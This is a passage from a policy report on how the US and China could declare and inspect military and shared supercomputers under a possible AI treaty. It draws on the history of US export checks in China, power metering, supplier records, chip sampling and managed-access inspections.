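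The argument against exempting military supercomputers is that a modern machine for weapons physics can also train AI. A state that wanted to hide a training run would have a strong reason to put its chips where inspectors couldn't go. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because that would make checking much harder, and an exemption would reward governments for putting them there.

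*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and calls for systems to monitor computing used in military AI. This proposal rests partly on the hypothesis that the amount of computing predicts particular risks better in military AI than in AI generally. The Chinese procurement evidence gives some reason to doubt this, since many army projects seem to be small. That is a reason not to expect too much of a declaration, but it doesn't justify exempting large machines.

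The need to keep locations secret is a weaker objection to declaring computers than it may seem. An enemy could use a register of computers to choose targets, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The 1991 START treaty included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams.

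Any rule that covered LineShine would also cover El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. Dongarra reports that El Capitan has 11,520 nodes with four AMD accelerators each, or about 46,000 accelerators. Each accelerator has almost the same FP16 peak as an H100, so on paper El Capitan has roughly four times LineShine's AI capacity. The rule would also cover other machines at American weapons laboratories, such as Venado at Los Alamos, which uses Nvidia chips. The US government would therefore face the same choice as the Chinese government about what to reveal, and an exemption for weapons simulation might protect more American computing than Chinese.

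A state can report a machine's location and capacity without revealing what it calculates, as the United States already does with El Capitan. The case for leaving weapons computers off the register is therefore much weaker than the case for keeping inspectors away from their programs. The draft treaty also offers a way to treat declared simulation machines differently, by restricting the number formats their chips may use. A laboratory that needed only FP64 might accept a block on FP16. CAEP would probably object, because it wants to use neural networks in its materials models and because many simulations now save time by doing part of their arithmetic in shorter formats.

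## How a declaration could be checked at secret sites

Foreign inspectors could probably confirm how large a computer at a weapons laboratory is without learning what it calculates. Confirming that nobody trains AI on it would be much harder, because the evidence is in the programs the laboratory most wants to hide. US officials had the same problem in the 1990s, when they tried to check on American supercomputers sold to China.

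### American supercomputers in China, 1996 to 1999

In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller for the American company Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Somebody resold it before delivery, and in March 1997 it arrived at a different institute, in Changsha. China Economic Review's *Sun settles over server sale* describes the machine as a 14-processor server and the Changsha institute as involved in military research.

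*High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the US House's 1999 Cox Committee report on China's acquisition of American technology, traces the paperwork. The reseller told Sun that the buyer was an educational institute in "Wuhan Province", a province that does not exist. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. It later told the US embassy that the institute did not exist, that the statements about the computer's use were fictitious, and that the real buyer was a corporation. That corporation reportedly belonged to the government's defence-industry commission.

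None of these accounts names NUDT. But NUDT is in Changsha and used the name Changsha Institute of Technology in the 1970s, so it may have been the recipient.

The United States got the computer back through diplomacy rather than inspection. China considered the purchase legal but asked to return the computer after Washington raised concerns, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997). It reached the United States in November 1997. Sun later paid $291,000 to settle with the Commerce Department over this sale and one to Egypt.

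Congress made checks compulsory in the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The relevant section, reprinted in *Title 50—War and National Defense*, required the Commerce Department to check every computer faster than 2 billion operations a second that was exported to China and certain other countries. Any modern phone exceeds that speed.

Over the next year exporters shipped 390 such computers to these countries, and officials completed checks on 104 of them. China received 191, of which officials checked one. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), by the audit office of Congress, gives the reasons for the other 190:

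- 105 arrived before June 1998, when China allowed no checks.
- 82 arrived later but without a Chinese government certificate naming the user, which China required for a visit.
- For three, the request was still pending.

The June 1998 agreement between the US and China did not oblige China to accept any particular visit. According to the Cox Committee, China treated US requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries do the checking. American officials could attend only by invitation, and China would not allow checks after a computer had been in the country for six months. The committee called these terms "wholly inadequate". A Commerce Department official gave a milder account, saying the Chinese ministry did its checks with the US commercial attaché present.

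Even a completed visit revealed little about a computer's use. The department told its inspectors to note the serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access and consider whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. But the inspectors had no specific computer training, and experts at the US weapons laboratories told auditors that a computer's use was easy to conceal. Although export licences could require daily inspection of usage logs and quarterly independent audits, Commerce officials admitted that they no longer reviewed logs and did not monitor any computer remotely.

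The checks had some value where governments allowed them. GAO reports that one visit outside China revealed that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

The Cox Committee also concluded that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It is unlikely to have learned this from the checks, because officials had completed only one in China.

### The 2004 understanding and later checks

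Access improved after April 2004, when the two countries' commerce ministries agreed on procedures for visits and a way to consult about disputes. That October, Kenneth Juster, the US official in charge of export controls, said his teams were meeting no resistance and had found no diversions, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) reported that two years after the agreement, both ministries still called its full implementation "essential", which suggests that it was incomplete.

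The checks were often superficial, so finding no diversions was only limited evidence that none had occurred. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), published shortly before the understanding, reviewed 428 checks in countries of concern. In 62 of them, agents had given a favourable rating without seeing the goods. Nine of the 25 companies the auditors contacted said officials had not asked about the licence conditions. China also limited the number of checks each year.

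China later stopped cooperating, and a US official said that before October 2022 it had allowed no checks for more than two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS then announced that it could put a company on the Entity List if BIS was not allowed to complete a check within 60 days, and it completed more than 130 checks in the following year. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still warns of this penalty. The penalty would not affect CAEP or NUDT, which are already on the list.

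BIS has also followed up poorly on its own checks. It approved 642 checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). When the auditors looked, 99 were still open, and officials had never carried out 23 of those, which BIS managers learned from the audit.

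In all these checks, the United States inspected its own exports and offered China no visits in return. A declaration regime would apply to both countries, so China would at least get something for its cooperation.

### What a declaration would list

A useful declaration would give each computer's location and operator, the type and number of its processors, its memory and network links, its peak speed in each number format, and its maximum power draw. Inspectors could start by checking whether the figures agree. For example, LineShine's 45,360 processors, at 241 trillion FP16 operations a second each, give a total of about 11 exaflop/s, which matches the figure Dongarra reports. The published figures for Tianhe-3 do not quite agree, and inspectors would want an explanation for the difference.

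This check only works on computers that a state has reported. CAEP could leave out a secret machine, and nothing on the form would reveal the omission. NUDT builds prototypes and often rebuilds them, so an accurate entry could be out of date within weeks. A shared center could describe its machine accurately without mentioning who uses it.

### Satellite images and heat

Satellites can photograph buildings, substations and cooling equipment without anyone's permission, and thermal sensors can measure how warm they are. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a large machine needs large cooling towers or banks of fans, which are hard to hide. A 40 MW machine cooled entirely by evaporating water would need about 1,400 tonnes of water a day.

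Smaller computers are much less conspicuous. A thousand H100s and their cooling draw about 1.4 MW, no more than many hospitals or factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

At Mianyang, CAEP has a research reactor and large lasers as well as computers, so an analyst could easily attribute heat to the wrong source. NUDT's addresses are in the middle of a large city, where a building housing a modest cluster would look like any other university building. Inspectors already know where the shared centers are, so new images would mainly show whether they are expanding.

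### Electricity use

Inspectors could examine electricity bills and transformer capacity, or install their own sealed meter. In China they would probably want the meter, because state-owned companies run the grid, so the records would come from the government under inspection. The meter would have to cover every supply line and generator. That would be hardest to confirm at CAEP, which could have its own power sources that inspectors don't know about.

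A 40 MW machine, slightly smaller than LineShine, would use about 350 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load and would probably need its own substation, so it would be easy to find. That much power could run about 28,600 H100s, but at LineShine's efficiency it would supply the equivalent of only about 10,500. Electricity use alone therefore gives the machine's AI capacity only to within a factor of about three, and newer chips would widen the range.

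Electricity use is even weaker evidence of the machine's purpose. A weapons simulation and an AI training run can both keep thousands of processors busy for days. Both alternate between calculating and exchanging data, the simulation at each time step and the training run with each batch of text. Detailed measurements from individual racks might show differences, but an operator could hide those differences by running extra calculations.

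Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work by power use would be difficult against a state trying to cheat. Temporary access to the programs would help inspectors learn how each kind of work uses power, but a weapons laboratory would be very unlikely to grant that access.

The draft treaty's limit on training makes the problem worse. At LineShine's efficiency and 35 percent utilisation, the 40 MW machine could do 10^24 operations in about three days. Such a run would use less than 1 percent of the machine's annual electricity, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the electricity to rule out a banned run. At a shared center, the meter would also combine the power use of many customers' jobs. A meter is still good for detecting a computer much larger than the declared one.

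### Supplier records

Inspectors can use supplier records to find missing chips. They would add up what factories produced and compare the total first with deliveries to server makers and data centers, then with what states declared. They could do this without entering a secret site, but they would need honest records from the companies.

In the Sun case, the paperwork named an institute that the Chinese ministry said did not exist. CAEP has bought American chips through small resellers, and BIS accused NUDT of buying under another name. NUDT also designs its own processors, and outsiders do not know who manufactured some of them. Purchase records for shared centers are probably better, since their machines are large public projects, but they don't identify the users.

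Small errors in a national total would also matter. If China has 1.9 million H100-equivalents, records covering 99 percent of them would omit 19,000, more than LineShine's capacity. Records would be more reliable for chips made after an agreement than for those already in China, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers may have brought in.

### Counting chips

Inspectors who can enter a machine room can check a random sample of nodes instead of opening every cabinet. If 1 percent of LineShine's 22,680 nodes contained undeclared hardware, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving security cameras behind to confirm that declared chips stay where they are.

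They also describe a way to locate chips remotely. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and the speed of its replies would limit how far it could be from them. The chip would have to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Existing Chinese processors would probably need new hardware for this, and at NUDT the organisation being inspected might also be designing that hardware.

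A count at a shared center would be fairly simple because the center already shows its machine to visitors and customers. At NUDT, inspectors might see unreleased processors that they could identify only by examining them closely, which the university would have good reasons to prevent. At CAEP, inspectors would first need permission to enter the site.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for entering a secret site. China and the United States joined it in 1997. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

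The host can then manage the inspectors' access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and let the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether substances listed in the treaty are present. If the host keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way.

At CAEP, inspectors could follow a covered route to a declared machine room, count the cabinets, open a random sample of nodes and leave without seeing a screen or a program. Like the chemical analysis, the hardware test could give only a yes-or-no result on whether the processors match the declared type and number. A match would not rule out a second machine room elsewhere on the site. Inspectors would need to visit other buildings at random, especially those with large power or cooling supplies.

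At NUDT, covers could hide the circuit boards of new designs, though inspectors would have to see enough to estimate the machine's speed. A shared center would be easier to inspect if it kept its secret work on physically separate equipment, because inspectors could treat that equipment as a small closed site and examine the rest openly. If only software separates secret jobs from ordinary ones, inspectors have no physical boundary to use.

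Some of the convention's rules would not suit computers. It lets hosts cover computer systems and log them off, which is reasonable when inspectors are looking for chemicals but would defeat an inspection of computing. The host also gets at least 12 hours' notice and can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Chemicals often leave traces in pipes and soil, but within five days an operator could stop a training run and delete the files. The operator would struggle to remove 22,680 nodes in that time, so challenge inspections are better suited to finding hardware than to proving how it was used.

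No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, so a state that has accepted managed access may still refuse it. Nuclear safeguards are an even weaker model, because the nuclear-weapon states' agreements let them exclude facilities from inspection for national security reasons.

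### Checks on the work itself

Inspectors can directly determine whether a known computer is training AI only by checking the jobs it runs. In a method researchers call compute accounting, the operator declares every job, inspectors verify a sample, and the two sides calculate whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a banned run.

Inspectors could verify an AI job by taking a saved copy of the model from partway through training, repeating a short stretch of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and comparing the results. Verifying a warhead simulation this way would require CAEP to hand over the simulation program, which it would refuse to do, as Livermore would with its own. If secret jobs go unchecked, three days of them a year on a machine like LineShine would be enough to hide a training run of 10^24 operations.

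Monitoring devices might let inspectors check a declaration without seeing the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper led by Mauricio Baker of RAND, describes sealed devices that would intercept the data passing between chips, and others that would measure power use. Security features inside the chips could also record traces of what the chips do. Baker and his colleagues expect that states could get around all of these until there is substantial further research.

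The Cox Committee described several devices that American developers were already working on in 1994, including a "black box" recorder for computers and an operating system that would run only approved programs. None had proved to be cheap, sensitive enough and hard to evade.

Scher and Thiergart also propose restricting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still run a finished language model, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large one together efficiently. This is promising for commercial data centers, but at a weapons laboratory it would also cripple large simulations, which need the same fast connections.

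At NUDT, a log from the chip or operating system would be weak evidence, because the university may have designed both. Shared centers are a better place to start, because most of their users do publishable research and a center could require anyone running a very large job to accept checks. Inspectors would have to add up each account's jobs, since a user can easily split a long training run into many short ones.

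### Keeping AI away from military sites

Scher and Thiergart advise separating AI clusters from sensitive military sites, which would avoid some of these problems. If states put their large AI clusters in ordinary data centers, inspectors could visit often and install equipment without going near warhead designs. Governments could also agree that any large undeclared AI cluster at a military site was a violation, so nobody would need to work out what it was calculating.

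Machines such as LineShine and El Capitan can run both simulations and AI work. To comply strictly, a weapons laboratory would have to give up such machines or disable part of their processors, which might slow its simulations. Separating the two kinds of work is easier with dedicated AI clusters.

At shared centers, governments could instead move the military customers out. China would then have to pay for more computers. Files offered for sale in 2026 suggest, if they are genuine, that weapons engineers use the Tianjin center, and those engineers would lose access to a much larger machine. Moving military customers out would also concentrate secret work in fewer places, where managed access would matter more.

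A partial rule seems more realistic. States could agree to build no new dedicated AI clusters at military sites, declare the existing simulation machines there, and let inspectors count their chips. Machines like El Capitan could still be used for hidden training, but both governments would know how much capacity was involved.

### Objections to inspection

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of their proposal. Chip counts carry less of this risk than job records, but some hardware details are revealing. For example, the amount of memory in each node could indicate the size of the problems a laboratory wants to solve. Negotiators could reduce the risk by asking only for the figures needed to calculate AI capacity.

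The Entity List already includes street addresses for CAEP and NUDT, so a register would help an attacker mainly if it gave the exact building, its power lines and its cooling system. The two governments could keep those details classified, as Washington and Moscow did with site diagrams under START.

Hidden sites are a more serious problem, especially if the limit on training is low. At 35 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s could do 10^24 operations in about 33 days, and the building would draw only 1.4 MW. A run of 10^25 operations would take the same chips 11 months, giving investigators more time to find the site.

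Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence and challenge inspections with reports from whistleblowers. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, so states could start using them soon. But they depend on people being willing to talk, and nuclear weapons scientists work under secrecy rules and could face severe punishment for breaking them.

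An institution already under sanctions has little reason to help check a declaration. But a treaty would oblige the Chinese government to cooperate, and the government can order an army university and a state laboratory to do the same. In return, it would want access to American sites or some relief from export controls.

The United States has tied export licensing to access for inspectors before. Juster said in 2004 that Washington could be more flexible with countries that allowed checks. It would be unlikely to relax controls on a nuclear weapons laboratory, but it might relax them for ordinary goods going to a shared center that accepted inspectors.

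### US-China talks in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety but have announced no plan to declare or inspect computers. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where LineShine is located. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Counting chips would not show whether either side was keeping to this agreement, because it concerns how armed forces use AI.

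*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The US rule on renting computing abroad took effect on the day of the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said new American curbs on AI chips were among the things that could test the improvement in relations.

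Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi and Trump also discussed nuclear arms with Vladimir Putin that day, in the first three-way talks between them. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) suggests the talks could prove historic or be a "quickly forgotten photo op".

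The two governments could start the new AI channel by exchanging declarations for LineShine and El Capitan, whose processors and speeds are already public, and letting each other's experts count a sample of the nodes. This would be a much smaller step than a treaty, and both sides would learn how well the procedure works without having to reveal the location of a secret computer.
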